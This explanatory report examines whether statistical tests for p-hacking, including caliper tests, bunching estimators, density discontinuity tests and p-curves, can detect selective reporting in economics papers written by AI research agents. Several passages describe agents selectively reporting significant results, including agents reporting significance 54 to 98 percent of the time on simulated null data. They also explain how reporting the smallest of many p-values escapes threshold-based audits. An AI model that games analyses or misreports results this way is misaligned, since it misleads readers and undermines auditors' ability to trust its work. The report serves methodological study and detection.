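# Can statistical tests detect p-hacking in papers written by AI research agents?

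## What p-hacking is, and what changes when an AI agent writes the paper

P-hacking means trying several analyses of the same data and reporting the ones that give a statistically significant, or otherwise wanted, result. A reader of the paper sees one analysis and takes its statistics at face value, which is justified only if nobody chose the analysis for its result. Social scientists have developed tests to detect traces of this selection in large collections of published results.

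AI agents can now fetch a dataset, run the regressions and write the whole paper, so researchers can apply those tests to a new kind of literature. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) reports that one platform, the University of Zurich's Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE), had generated 1,000 economics papers by 13 April 2026. The economist Scott Cunningham asked whether the agents that wrote 651 of them p-hack, in the blog post behind Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*.

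### An estimate and the 5 percent line

Suppose a study estimates that participants in a job-training programme earn 40 dollars a month more than similar people who did not take part. A different sample would have given a somewhat different estimate, and the standard error measures how much estimates typically vary from sample to sample. The z-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, so if the standard error is 20 dollars, the z-statistic is 2.0.

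Suppose the programme has no effect, an assumption statisticians call the null hypothesis. In a large sample, the z-statistic would then follow a bell curve centred on zero, and it would land at least 2.0 away from zero, in either direction, about 4.6 percent of the time. That frequency, 0.046, is the p-value. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, which is the same as a z-statistic above 1.96 or below −1.96, so this result is significant. If the analyst leaves out one control variable and the estimate slips to 36 dollars with the same standard error, the z-statistic falls to 1.8 and the p-value rises to 0.072. The result is then no longer significant, although the evidence is almost the same.

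*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines a p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were correct. A p-value of 0.046 therefore does not mean that there is a 4.6 percent chance that the programme is useless. One easily missed assumption the paper lists is that the analyst did not use intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. P-hacking violates this assumption. Even if every regression is calculated correctly, the reported p-value will be too small, because the calculation assumes a single test and ignores the analyst's search through other analyses.

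### What searching does to the error rate

When the null hypothesis is true, one test has a 5 percent chance of coming out significant anyway. Run 20 independent tests of true null hypotheses, and the chance that none of them comes out significant is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36 percent. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

If an analyst runs 20 independent tests at the 5 percent significance level where no real effect exists, the chance of at least one false positive to report is 64 percent. With ten tests it is 40 percent. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, got roughly that figure when they simulated a researcher who tries up to ten uncorrelated outcome measures until one is significant. Larger samples did not lower the false-positive rate, but it fell as the outcomes became more strongly correlated.

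Most real searches run correlated tests. A second regression on the same people, with one more control variable, reuses nearly all of the chance variation in the first. If 20 specifications always gave the same answer, the error rate would be back at 5 percent. For ordinary two-sided tests, the error rate across 20 specifications is at most 64 percent, and how far a search falls below that depends on how different its specifications are. Swapping one control for another adds little to the error rate, while switching the outcome from earnings to health adds almost as much as an independent test would.

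Selection can raise the false positive rate even when it is weak and unintentional. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives an example with two candidate analyses. The analyst reports the first with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is its p-value, and otherwise reports the second. A p-value of 0.10 therefore gives the first analysis a 90 percent chance of being reported, and a p-value of 0.60 gives it a 40 percent chance. The rule does not use the 0.05 threshold. Under a true null hypothesis, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the analyst reports the first analysis half the time. When the analyst does report it, the chance that its p-value is at most *u* is 2*u* − *u*². For *u* = 0.05, that chance is 9.75 percent, nearly double the 5 percent expected without selection.

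### Neighbours of p-hacking

Several other things can make a published result wrong or misleading, and people often run them together with p-hacking.

Publication bias is selection among finished studies. Journals reject null results, or authors never submit them, so the published literature no longer represents the work researchers did. Stefan and Schönbrodt distinguish this from p-hacking, a term they reserve for what a researcher does within a single dataset. P-hacking in this sense includes specification search, in which the researcher varies the model, sample, controls or outcome measure.

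Two careful analysts with the same data will often choose different samples or controls and get different estimates, even though neither chose them to produce a particular result. Economists call the extra spread from this honest variation "nonstandard errors". It makes any single estimate less certain than its standard error implies, but unlike p-hacking, it doesn't systematically push results towards significance.

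Papers can also contain plain mistakes. Gunsilius and colleagues found one in a data file distributed by another team, which listed the wrong country for survey respondents, probably because of a faulty merge. The results hardly changed when they rebuilt the file. Fabrication, the invention of data or results, is a separate problem. Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* describes its pipeline as using real public data and never simulating or fabricating any.

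The boundary between debugging and p-hacking is not completely sharp. An analyst who looks for bugs only when a result is disappointing is selecting on the result, even if every bug is real and every fix is correct. An agent does the same if it re-examines its code after a p-value of 0.30 but starts writing the paper after a p-value of 0.03.

Statistical tests for p-hacking can detect only p-hacking and publication bias. Errors unrelated to significance don't make p-values cluster at the significance threshold, and someone who fabricates numbers with a natural-looking spread will pass. The tests also have trouble distinguishing p-hacking from publication bias. In *Detecting p-hacking*, Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2021) work out the conditions that the distribution of p-values across studies must meet when nobody has p-hacked, and point out that when publication bias is also present, a violation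 of those conditions could come from either.

Such a test also cannot show that a single paper was p-hacked. An honest study of a modest real effect will often produce a z-statistic of 2.0, and a long search may produce one too. The evidence comes from relative frequencies across many results. If a thousand results include far more z-statistics just above 1.96 than just below it, some form of selection is a good explanation, but the comparison does not show which of the results just above 1.96 came from searching.

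### From question to manuscript

A large language model generates text one fragment at a time. It becomes an agent when some of that text can trigger actions. The model writes a command, a separate program runs it, the output is added to the model's input, and the cycle repeats. A coding agent can read files, write code and run it. In this report, an AI research agent is one that chooses or receives a question, runs the analysis and writes the paper with little or no human help. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes any language model system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next step within that stage.

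Many papers have human authors who delegate the analysis to an agent. In a survey of 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026, Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) found that 20 percent of respondents, and 39 percent of the economists among them, regularly used coding agents. These shares may be too high because the respondents had volunteered for a study that offered free access to a coding agent. In these mixed cases, the human can also select results by changing the instructions after seeing one.

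Gunsilius and colleagues use the example of a study of the minimum wage and employment. The agent starts from a prompt, which may spell out the full research design or only ask for something interesting. The looser the prompt, the more the agent decides after it has opened the data. If it chooses its hypothesis then, it can write the introduction around a pattern it has already seen. Psychologists call this HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known), and in practice it overlaps with p-hacking.

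The agent must also decide whether to study teenagers or adults, which years and comparison states to include, and whether to measure employment or hours worked. Each choice can be defensible, and each gives a somewhat different estimate. A human would face the same choices, and an agent that made them all before running any analysis would not have selected among results.

After its first regression, the agent has an estimate and a p-value in its working text, and it makes every later choice knowing them, even the well-justified ones. It might drop an odd-looking state or add a control that the literature recommends. The p-value is still valid if the agent would have made the same change whatever the first result had been, but not if that result prompted the change, as when the agent switches to teenagers because adults showed no effect. The finished code will usually look the same either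 way.

Selection can happen at two more points after the regressions are run. When drafting the paper, the agent decides which estimate to put in the abstract, which to put in an appendix table and which to leave out. If the system around the agent then scores drafts and holds back the weak ones, a preference for significant findings in that scoring amounts to an automated form of publication bias.

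An agent has a lot of room to steer an analysis toward a chosen result. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey and opposite goals. One agent reported a link between vitamin D and depression (p = 0.0006), and the other reported no link (p = 0.855). It is less clear how readily agents use this room. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked four leading agents for a compelling finding on simulated data with no effects, the agents reported significance between 54 and 98 percent of the time. But in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), an explicit instruction to look for confirming results barely changed the agents' estimates.

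### Why an agent is not just another author

AI agents have made it easy to try many analyses. Stefan and Schönbrodt assumed that researchers do not automate p-hacking, so they simulated at most ten outcomes. In Shin's *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a coding agent went through 661 experiments over three runs to improve a forecasting method. It was optimising forecast accuracy rather than p-values, but the loop would be the same. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) ties the risk of specification search to the effort of one more run and the number of defensible choices. That paper is about experiments in which AI agents are the participants, but its reasoning also applies to an agent analysing economic data, which reduces the effort of each run while leaving about as many defensible choices as before.

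This affects how easy p-hacking is to detect, as well as how tempting it is. A tired researcher who stops at the first significant result tends to stop just past the threshold, where several of the tests for p-hacking focus. An AI agent can keep running analyses and report the one with the smallest p-value. Among 200 independent tests of true null hypotheses, the smallest p-value is below 0.0035 half the time, which corresponds to a z-statistic above 2.9. An agent that reported only that result would have p-hacked heavily without leaving any results near the significance threshold of 1.96.

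Authorship is also concentrated. APE's thousand papers come from one platform, while a thousand papers in economics journals come from many people with different habits. If APE's agents share a habit, such as favouring one estimator or rounding in a fixed way, it recurs across papers and the results are not independent. Suppose an auditor collects 100 results close to the threshold and finds 60 on the significant side. If the results were independent and equally likely to fall on either side, 60 or more would be significant about 3 percent of the time, which looks suspicious. But if the results came in blocks of five that always fell on the same side, the auditor would in effect have 20 observations, 12 of them significant, and 12 or more would happen by chance about 25 percent of the time.

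The last difference, which helps an auditor, is that an agent can repeat an analysis with no memory of the first attempt, as an economist cannot. A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless someone feeds it back in, so the agent can start over from the same prompt. Software can also record every command the agent runs. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) used such logs, together with the code and the paper, to judge whether AI systems had reported only their best runs. These records are often unavailable, though. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems, mostly in machine learning, and found that code was available for 83 percent of them, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38 percent.

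Without those records, an auditor has only the finished papers and perhaps their final code. Economists have always had roughly the same material when studying one another's work, which is why the existing tests are appealing. But researchers designed those tests for a literature of many separate authors, mostly searching by hand. Can the tests also detect p-hacking by agents, and if they find none, is that a reason to believe the agents did not p-hack?

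## Theory: tests for an excess of results at the significance threshold

Caliper tests, bunching estimators and density discontinuity tests all check whether a large collection of papers has too many z-statistics just above 1.96 and too few just below it. Searches that stop at the first significant result leave this pattern. The tests differ in how they estimate the distribution expected without p-hacking, and most disputes about them are over that step.

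### The caliper test

Gerber and Malhotra (2008) introduced the caliper test in *Do Statistical Reporting Standards Affect What Is Published?* to look for publication bias in two leading political science journals. The analyst picks a threshold *c*, usually 1.96, and a width *h*, then counts the absolute z-statistics between *c* − *h* and *c* and those between *c* and *c* + *h*. According to Replicability Index's *Publication Bias*, Gerber and Malhotra recommended widths of 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent of the threshold. A 10 percent caliper compares the number of results from 1.764 to 1.96 with the number from 1.96 to 2.156.

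The null hypothesis is that a result inside the window is equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold. If the window holds *N* results and *k* of them are significant, the p-value is the chance of getting at least *k* heads in *N* tosses of a fair coin:

P = Σ (from *m* = *k* to *N*) C(*N*, *m*) × 0.5^*N*,

where C(*N*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* results out of *N*. The test is usually one-sided, because selection for significance should push results upwards.

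For 60 results above the threshold and 40 below, the formula gives a p-value of 0.028, so the test rejects at the 5 percent level. With 100 results in total, at least 59 must be above the threshold for the test to reject at that level. Gerber and Malhotra reported a much stronger rejection, at the 1 in 32 billion level.

A rejection is equally consistent with p-hacking and publication bias. For example, a published split of 60 significant to 40 insignificant results near the threshold could have started as 50 of each, with p-hacking making ten insignificant results significant, or as 60 of each, with twenty insignificant results never published. Gerber and Malhotra did not try to separate the two explanations, and defined publication bias broadly, to include any practice that biases published estimates.

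The coin-tossing formula also assumes that the results are independent, but several estimates from one paper rarely are. In *Methods Matter* (2020), Brodeur, Cook and Heyes applied the binomial test, which they call a randomization test, to results from 25 economics journals. Their findings did not change when they repeated the test with one randomly chosen result from each table. This check addresses dependence within a table, but not habits shared across papers.

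### Why the window has to be narrow

Even with independent results and no selection, the honest split is only approximately even. Each study's z-statistic varies around a centre, μ, which is the true effect divided by the standard error. When there is no effect, μ is 0 and 1.96 lies far down the right-hand slope of the bell curve, so results become rarer as z rises. When μ is 2.8, the study has an 80 percent chance of detecting its effect (80 percent power). Results near 1.96 then become more common as z rises, because 1.96 is on the left-hand slope. A literature is a mixture of such curves, so its density is smooth but not necessarily flat at 1.96.

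Write *g* for the density and *g*′ for its slope. For a small window, the expected share of results above the threshold is about

1/2 + (*h*/4) × *g*′(*c*)/*g*(*c*),

so halving the width halves the bias. The table gives the exact shares for a literature in which every study has the same power and nobody selects anything.

| Power of every study | *h* = 0.1 | *h* = 0.2 | *h* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
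| No true effects (5% significant) | 45% | 40% | 28% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 52% | 54% | 60% |
| 95% | 54% | 58% | 69% |

If studies have 80 percent power, honest researchers would produce an average of 60 significant results against 40 nonsignificant ones with a window of 0.5. With a window of 0.1, they would average 52 against 48, and would get 60 or more significant results about 7 percent of the time. If none of the studied effects existed, they would get 60 or more in the 0.1 window about 0.2 percent of the time.

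The bias can also hide p-hacking. If no effects exist and nobody p-hacks, 28 of every 100 results in the wide window are significant. Analysts could push 22 of the 72 insignificant results over the threshold, and this would only make the two counts equal. Something like this may explain the randomised trials in Brodeur and colleagues' data. Only 46.7 percent of the trials' results within 0.5 of the threshold were significant, yet the smallest windows showed a statistically significant excess of significant results.

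A narrow window reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. An expected split of 52 to 48 is too small to detect among 100 results. Among 10,000, it is four standard errors from an even split, and the test will almost certainly reject. Replicability Index cites simulations by Schneck in which the 5 percent caliper kept an acceptable false-positive rate, while the 10 and 15 percent calipers gave too many false positives when the number of studies was large. It also describes a simulation of fewer than 200 studies, with high average power and no bias, in which the caliper test reported bias every time. It recommends plotting the z-statistics first and distrusting the test if the density is still rising among the significant results.

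### Comparing groups, and allowing for the worst case

If the honest split is unknown, one option is to borrow it from a group of papers that seems relatively clean. Brodeur and colleagues do this with a regression version of the caliper test. They keep the 5,202 results with z-statistics between 1.46 and 2.46 and model the probability that a result is significant:

Pr(significant) = Φ(α + journal effects + *X*′δ + γ·DID + λ·IV + φ·RDD).

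Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. *X* holds controls such as the authors' experience and how the paper reports its statistics. The last three terms mark the research method: difference-in-differences (DID), which compares changes over time in treated and untreated groups; instrumental variables (IV), which use an outside source of variation in the treatment; and regression discontinuity (RDD), which compares cases on either side of a cut-off. Randomised trials are the omitted group, so γ, λ and φ measure how much more often estimates from the other methods fall on the significant side of the threshold than estimates from trials do. The standard errors allow for correlation within an article, and weights prevent articles with dozens of estimates from dominating.

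The null hypothesis here is that two methods have the same split, not that the split is even for either method. A test of AI-written papers could use the same equation with an indicator for AI authorship and human papers as the omitted group. If both groups p-hacked equally, the indicator's coefficient would be zero.

The comparison works only if the two groups would have had the same split without selection, which requires similar true effects and similar power. Brodeur and colleagues recognise that the underlying distributions may differ, and they narrow the window to reduce the effect of such differences. They also address the concern that researchers may choose sample sizes just large enough to reach significance, which would create a pile-up without p-hacking. Researchers have most control over sample size in randomised trials, so that pile-up should be largest in the baseline group.

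Uri Simonsohn, a psychologist who refereed the paper, objects to the comparison on different grounds. In *p-hacking fast and slow* (2020), he accepts that unequal counts on either side of the threshold reveal selective reporting, but denies that a larger imbalance means more of it. Dropping 57 observations from a regression with 25,000 usually changes the p-value only slightly, so an analyst who searches this way, which he calls slow p-hacking, tends to stop just below 0.05. In fast p-hacking, such as switching to an unrelated comparison in an experiment, the p-value can fall from 0.72 to 0.001 in one step. In his simulations, a slow search (successive results correlated at 0.75) and a fast one (no correlation) both raised the false-positive rate from 5 to about 30 percent, but only the slow search produced bunching at the threshold.

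The authors replied that randomised trials offer less room for fast p-hacking, since they involve many collaborators, often have preregistered plans and report to funders. Simonsohn called these good arguments but still thinks nobody knows how much fast and slow p-hacking each method involves. By the same reasoning, an agent that swaps outcomes may do more damage than one that swaps controls, yet leave a smaller pile-up of results at the significance threshold.

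Another repair needs no baseline group. In *Testing for and Evaluating the Extent of Selective Reporting*, Kudrin (2025) lists the composite null hypothesis as a basic difficulty. The distribution of p-values without selection depends on the power of the underlying studies, so many different distributions are consistent with no selection. Kudrin's robust caliper test allows for the least favourable of them. It subtracts the count below the threshold from the count above, divides the difference by the number of results in the whole collection, and compares this gap with the largest one that honest studies could produce, whatever their true effects. With *h* = 0.1, that largest gap is 0.24 percent of all results, which would occur if every study had a μ of about 3. With *h* = 0.5, it is 5.8 percent.

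If the counts of 60 and 40 come from a window of 0.1 in a collection of 2,000 results, the gap is 20 out of 2,000, or 1 percent, with a standard error of about half a percentage point. The gap exceeds the bound by 0.76 points, or 1.5 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.06. The robust test therefore narrowly fails to reject, whereas the ordinary caliper test rejected on the same counts. If the counts come instead from a window of 0.5 in a collection of 400, the gap is 5 percent, which is inside the bound, so the robust test finds no evidence of p-hacking.

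When the robust test rejects, an unlucky mixture of true effects is no longer a likely explanation, although publication bias still is. The test will miss a good deal of p-hacking, because few literatures resemble the worst case. It still needs standard errors that account for correlation between results from the same paper.

### Bunching estimators

A caliper test checks whether there is an excess of results at the significance threshold, while a bunching estimator tries to measure the size of that excess. The bunching estimator needs a counterfactual density, an estimate of what the distribution would have looked like if nobody had selected on significance. Public economists use the same approach to measure how many taxpayers cluster at an income threshold.

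The usual procedure starts by sorting the z-statistics into narrow bins. The analyst marks off a region around 1.96 where selection might have moved results, fits a smooth curve to the bins outside that region, and continues the curve across it. Excess mass is the number of results above the threshold beyond what the curve predicts. Missing mass is the shortfall below it. For a region of width *w* above the threshold, the bunching ratio is

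*R* = observed results in (*c*, *c* + *w*) ÷ counterfactual results in (*c*, *c* + *w*).

The null hypothesis is *R* = 1, and *R* − 1 is the proportional excess.

If the curve predicts 52 results above the threshold and 48 below, and the data contain 60 and 40, then *R* is 60/52, or 1.15. The data have eight more results above the threshold than predicted and eight fewer below it. If the curve instead predicts 60 and 40, *R* is 1. Some analysts skip the curve and divide the count above by the count below, which gives 1.5 in both cases. This ratio is another form of the caliper comparison and also assumes a flat density. The two ratios are easy to confuse, and a reported bunching ratio is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

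In counts, an excess of results above the significance threshold and a matching shortfall below it show that analysts moved results across the threshold, because unpublished null results would create only the shortfall. But researchers normally work with shares of the published total. When null results go unpublished, the shares of all the other results rise, so an excess can appear above the threshold even if analysts moved nothing. Searching can also begin far below the threshold, which spreads out the shortfall and makes it hard to find.

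The choice of excluded region also matters. An agent can get a z-statistic near 2.9 by reporting the best of 200 null tests. If the excluded region ends at 2.5, the test uses such results to fit the curve that is meant to show the distribution without p-hacking.

### How Brodeur and co-authors build the counterfactual

Brodeur and colleagues use the far tail to estimate how z-statistics would be distributed without p-hacking. They assume that nobody has a reason to p-hack a z-statistic above 5, so that part of the distribution should be unaffected. For each research method, they search for a non-central t distribution with the same share of its mass above 5 as the observed results. This bell-like curve has two parameters: the degrees of freedom, which control how heavy the tails are, and the non-centrality parameter, which moves the curve away from zero. They try whole-number degrees of freedom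 up to 10 and vary the non-centrality parameter in steps of 0.01.

For difference-in-differences papers, 15.2 percent of the z-statistics are above 5. The best-fitting curve has 2 degrees of freedom and a non-centrality parameter of 1.81, and it puts 15.1 percent there. The excess between any two values *a* and *b* is then

[*F*obs(*b*) − *F*obs(*a*)] − [*F*t(*b*) − *F*t(*a*)],

where *F*obs is the observed share of results below a value and *F*t is the share under the fitted curve. Between 1.96 and 2.58, the region of significance at the 5 but not the 1 percent level, instrumental-variable papers have an excess equal to 4.1 percent of all their results. That is 30 percent more than the curve predicts, a bunching ratio of 1.3.

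In the same paper, the estimated excess depends heavily on the curve used as the counterfactual. When Brodeur and colleagues instead use the observed distribution for randomised trials, the excess for instrumental variables rises from 4.1 to 5.4 percent. The excess for difference-in-differences more than triples, from 0.8 percent to about half the instrumental-variables figure. This alternative also finds far too many results between 2.58 and 5 for every method other than randomised trials. Brodeur and colleagues attribute that to its assumption that all methods study effects of the same size, and they prefer the fitted curves.

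Simonsohn also thinks the fitted curves are the wrong shape. A t distribution has one hump, but the distribution of test statistics in a literature that mixes real effects with null ones can easily have two. Suppose half the published tests are placebo checks, run where no effect should exist, with z-statistics centred on 0, and the other half study policies that work, with z-statistics centred on 4. Even without p-hacking, the plot will have a dip around 2. Anyone who fits a one-humped curve to it will conclude that results are missing from the dip.

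Simonsohn then chose a mixture of two t distributions that involves no selection and closely reproduces the shape of the published difference-in-differences data. Fitting a single t distribution to this mixture produced "missing" results to the left of 1.96. He says that nobody can derive the right shape from statistical principles, and that the measured shortfall therefore reflects the analyst's choice of model. He does not claim that his own mixture is the true one.

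Brodeur and colleagues had also tried matching the tail above 3 instead of above 5 and adding a parameter for scale, and these versions generally gave larger estimates of publication bias. But all of these versions used a single t distribution, so they do not answer the objection. The parts of their response that Simonsohn quotes concern fast and slow p-hacking, and do not answer it either. The tail above 5 also provides very little information about how many studies of null effects a literature contains, because z-statistics that high come almost entirely from studies with large effects.

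*Star Wars* (Brodeur, Lé and colleagues, 2016), the older paper behind this method, has drawn a formal correction. Brodeur and colleagues examined 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals and found a two-humped distribution, with too few p-values between 0.25 and 0.10 and too many just under 0.05. They assumed a distribution of results before selection and let the chance of publication rise with the z-statistic. This model could not reproduce part of the observed distribution, equal to 10 to 20 percent of marginally significant results, which they attributed to researchers choosing significant specifications.

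David Roodman challenged parts of this reasoning and wrote a correction with the original authors, *Corrigendum to "Star Wars"* (Roodman, Brodeur and colleagues, 2026). They concede that the original paper compared its candidate curves unfairly. It stretched the Cauchy distribution, a very heavy-tailed curve, to fit the data, but did not do the same for the t distributions.

They also withdraw a claim that publication bias alone could not turn a steadily falling density into one with two peaks. In their counterexample, nobody p-hacks and results follow a standard normal distribution, but while every significant result is published, only one in ten of the others is. The density of published results has one peak at 0 and another at 1.96, the second about 1.5 times as high as the first.

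The authors still think it unlikely that selection alone explains the real data, and they describe their estimates as conservative lower bounds. But those bounds depend on the assumed starting distribution, which is what the dispute is about.

A smaller objection is that smoothing can distort the plots. *Star Wars at Central Banks* (2021), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper that reproduced the 2016 results, found that the first hump was in many cases an artefact of smoothing. Smoothing spreads each observation to both sides. Near zero, this puts some of the mass on negative values, which an absolute z-statistic cannot take, so the curve dips at zero and appears to peak further right. The error did not affect the main quantitative conclusions.

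### Density discontinuity tests

The null hypothesis of a density discontinuity test is that the density of results does not jump at the significance threshold of 1.96. The analyst fits one curve to the results just below 1.96 and another to those just above, extends both to 1.96, and divides the difference between their heights there by its standard error. The test does not require a flat density or a model of the whole distribution.

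These tests have a stronger justification than the others. Sampling error gives each study's z-statistic a smooth, bell-shaped distribution, and a mixture of such distributions is also smooth, whatever the true effects are. Without selective reporting, the distribution of z-statistics across studies can slope steeply at 1.96, or even have a hump there, but it cannot have a step.

The caliper test gives the same p-value, 0.028, to two collections that each have 60 results above the threshold and 40 below, even if only one has a jump at the threshold. The jump can be seen by counting the results within 0.5 of the threshold in bins of width 0.25. In the first collection, the four bins hold 17, 23, 28 and 32 results from left to right, which is roughly what honest studies with 80 percent power would give. A straight line through the two bins below the threshold reaches 26 at the threshold, and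 so does a line through the two bins above it, so there is no jump. In the second collection, the bins hold 20, 20, 30 and 30 results, so the height jumps from 20 to 30 at the threshold.

A discontinuity test is less precise than a caliper test, so it needs many more results near the threshold. With only 100 results, the jump in the second collection is less than one standard error, because the test has to extend each line from a few noisy counts.

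A convincing jump means that results were treated differently depending on which side of 1.96 they fell on, but p-hacking need not be the cause. In Roodman and colleagues' counterexample, publication bias alone makes the density jump tenfold at 1.96. Rounding can also make the density less smooth. A coefficient printed as 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 gives a z-statistic of exactly 2, whatever the unrounded numbers were. In a published comment on *Methods Matter*, adjusting for rounding removed the caliper-test evidence for difference-in-differences papers at the 5 percent threshold.

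The absence of a jump at 1.96 in the distribution of test statistics is weak evidence of honest reporting, because an agent that always reports its smallest p-value doesn't produce one. A test could detect that kind of search only from the shape of the distribution further from the threshold.

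## Theory: tests that use the shape of the significant results

P-curve analysis and z-curve use every significant result in a collection, including those far from the significance threshold. Both work because real effects and chance produce different patterns of significant results. P-curve analysis tests whether selective reporting could explain all the results in a set. Z-curve estimates how much power the studies had and uses that to estimate how many nonsignificant results are missing.

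### The p-curve and its skew

*P-Curve* (Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, 2014) defines the p-curve as the distribution of the statistically significant p-values in a set of studies. The curve leaves out p-values above 0.05 because researchers often don't publish them.

When there is no effect, all p-values are equally likely, so half of the significant ones are below 0.025 and the p-curve is flat.

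When there is an effect, small p-values are more common, so the p-curve is right-skewed. In studies with 50 percent power, the z-statistics follow a bell curve centred on about 1.96, so half of them are significant. A p-value below 0.025 requires a z-statistic above 2.24, which is 0.28 above the centre, and 38.9 percent of the curve lies beyond that point. The share of significant p-values below 0.025 is 0.389/0.5, or 78 percent.

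The table gives the expected shape for several kinds of study. In the last two rows, no effects exist and an analyst runs many independent tests but reports only the smallest p-value.

| Share of significant results with | *p* below 0.001 | *p* below 0.025 | *p* from 0.04 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, one test | 2% | 50% | 20% |
| 50% power | 18% | 78% | 7% |
| 80% power | 39% | 89% | 3% |
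| No effect, smallest of 20 | 3% | 62% | 13% |
| No effect, smallest of 200 | 18% | 99% | under 0.1% |

The simplest test for right skew counts how many of the significant p-values are below 0.025. Suppose 15 of 20 are. If none of the effects were real and nobody had searched, each p-value would have an even chance of being below 0.025, and 15 or more would be there only 2.1 percent of the time. The test therefore rejects the flat curve at the 5 percent level. With 14, the probability would be 5.8 percent, so the test would not reject it.

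A count ignores how small the p-values are, so Simonsohn and colleagues preferred a method due to the statistician Ronald Fisher. It divides each p-value by 0.05, takes logarithms and adds them up:

*X* = −2 Σ ln(*p*ᵢ/0.05).

If the curve is flat, *X* for 20 results follows a chi-squared distribution with 40 degrees of freedom and exceeds 55.8 only 5 percent of the time. Suppose eight of the 20 p-values are 0.001, four are 0.008, three are 0.02, two are 0.03 and three are 0.04. Then *X* is 86.1, which has a p-value of about 0.00003. If instead 15 of the p-values were 0.02 and five were 0.03, the count would still be 15 to 5, but *X* would be only 32.6, with a p-value of 0.79.

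A left-skewed p-curve has more p-values just below 0.05 than near zero. Neither real effects nor null effects produce that shape in ordinary tests, so it suggests that analysts searched and stopped when they reached significance. Simonsohn and colleagues simulated a researcher who tests after every five participants per group and stops once *p* is below 0.05. When there was no real effect, the curve was left-skewed. A fast search through independent analyses instead produces a flat curve, with no bunching.

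They also tried the method on 20 randomised experiments in a social psychology journal for which the researchers reported results only with a control variable. They suspected the researchers had added it after the simpler analysis failed to give a significant result. The p-curve was left-skewed (*p* = 0.031). Twenty experiments without such warning signs gave a strongly right-skewed curve, although it rose again near 0.05.

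P-hacked results can still be right-skewed. When Simonsohn and colleagues simulated the same stopping rule in studies with 79 percent power, the curve stayed markedly right-skewed. They say that a right-skewed set has "evidential value", meaning that selective reporting cannot be the only explanation for it. That conclusion fails if an analyst reports the smallest of many p-values. Among significant results, the smallest p-value from 20 null tests is below 0.025 about as often as the p-value from an honest study with 15 percent power.

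A curve may not be significantly right-skewed because it contains too few results. A second test therefore checks whether the curve is flatter than studies with 33 percent power would produce. The curve for three p-values of 0.040, 0.045 and 0.049 is significantly flatter (*p* = 0.003), and Simonsohn and colleagues would say that the set lacks evidential value. For p-values of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, neither test is significant, so the set is inconclusive.

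A biased estimate also produces right skew. In one example, people assigned to eat eggs also had to exercise more, so studies find that eating eggs improves health. The p-curve would be right-skewed even if eggs did nothing. An economics paper that omits an important variable has the same problem. Bruns and Ioannidis argued in 2016 that, in observational data, p-curves from true effects and from p-hacked null effects cannot be reliably told apart. P-curve's developers disputed this on their blog, Data Colada, and claimed in the post's title that p-curve will identify replicable findings. But an omitted variable can bias an estimate in the same direction in every new sample, so a replicable finding can still be wrong about cause and effect.

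### One focal result per study

The p-values in a p-curve must test the hypothesis of interest, be uniformly distributed when that hypothesis is false, and be independent of one another. In practice, analysts therefore take one focal result from each study, with a few exceptions. Simonsohn and colleagues ask analysts to fix the selection rule in advance and publish a table quoting each study's hypothesis and the result they took from it. If a study has several equally suitable results, the analyst should repeat the p-curve with a different choice instead of including them all in one curve.

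The focal result is the one that tests the paper's claim, even if another number is more prominent. If a paper claims that a training programme helps women more than men, that is the test of the difference between the two effects. The difference usually reaches significance only when the effect on women alone has a very small p-value, so a p-curve of the effects on women would be right-skewed even if the claimed differences did not exist.

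The focal result is still the test of the stated hypothesis even if an agent wrote that hypothesis after seeing the data, because Simonsohn and colleagues count this practice, known as HARKing, as p-hacking.

Using every p-value in a paper can hide p-hacking completely. In *Falsely Reassuring*, Simonsohn (2015) reexamined the experiments reported only with a control variable. Their focal p-values, 23 by his later count, gave the left-skewed curve. When he collected all 712 p-values from the same papers, the curve was strongly right-skewed. The researchers had a clear reason to p-hack only 3 percent of these p-values. Many of the others came from control variables or from checks that an experimental manipulation had worked.

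The same problem affects economics. Simonsohn notes that the *Star Wars* dataset averages about 90 p-values per paper, even after many irrelevant ones were removed. One paper in it finds that a mayor's party does not predict policy. To show why its research design was needed, the paper also reports naive regressions with highly significant but spurious results, which the dataset also includes. An agent can add such tables with almost no effort, and if an audit collects every coefficient, adding more of them could make the agent's papers look more credible.

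### What shapes are possible without p-hacking

The p-curve tests were justified with examples and simulations. Elliott and colleagues derived which shapes the p-curve can take when nobody p-hacks, for any mixture of large, small and null effects. Their p-curve includes p-values above 0.05. The curve for a collection of studies is a weighted average of the individual studies' curves. For most common tests, each of those curves is flat or falling when nobody p-hacks, so the average cannot rise.

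For t-tests, the usual tests of a single coefficient, they proved that the p-curve is completely monotone, meaning that its derivatives alternate in sign. The curve falls as *p* rises, the fall becomes less steep, this flattening slows, and the pattern continues through every higher derivative.

This condition restricts the whole curve, so it can reveal p-hacking that a test for a bump at 0.05 would miss. Suppose the five bins of width 0.01 below 0.05 hold 60, 58, 30, 27 and 25 results, in order of increasing *p*. The counts fall at every step, with no bump near 0.05. But the drops are 2, 28, 3 and 2, and without p-hacking each drop should be no larger than the one before it, apart from sampling error. An agent that kept searching until *p* was below 0.02 could leave this pattern.

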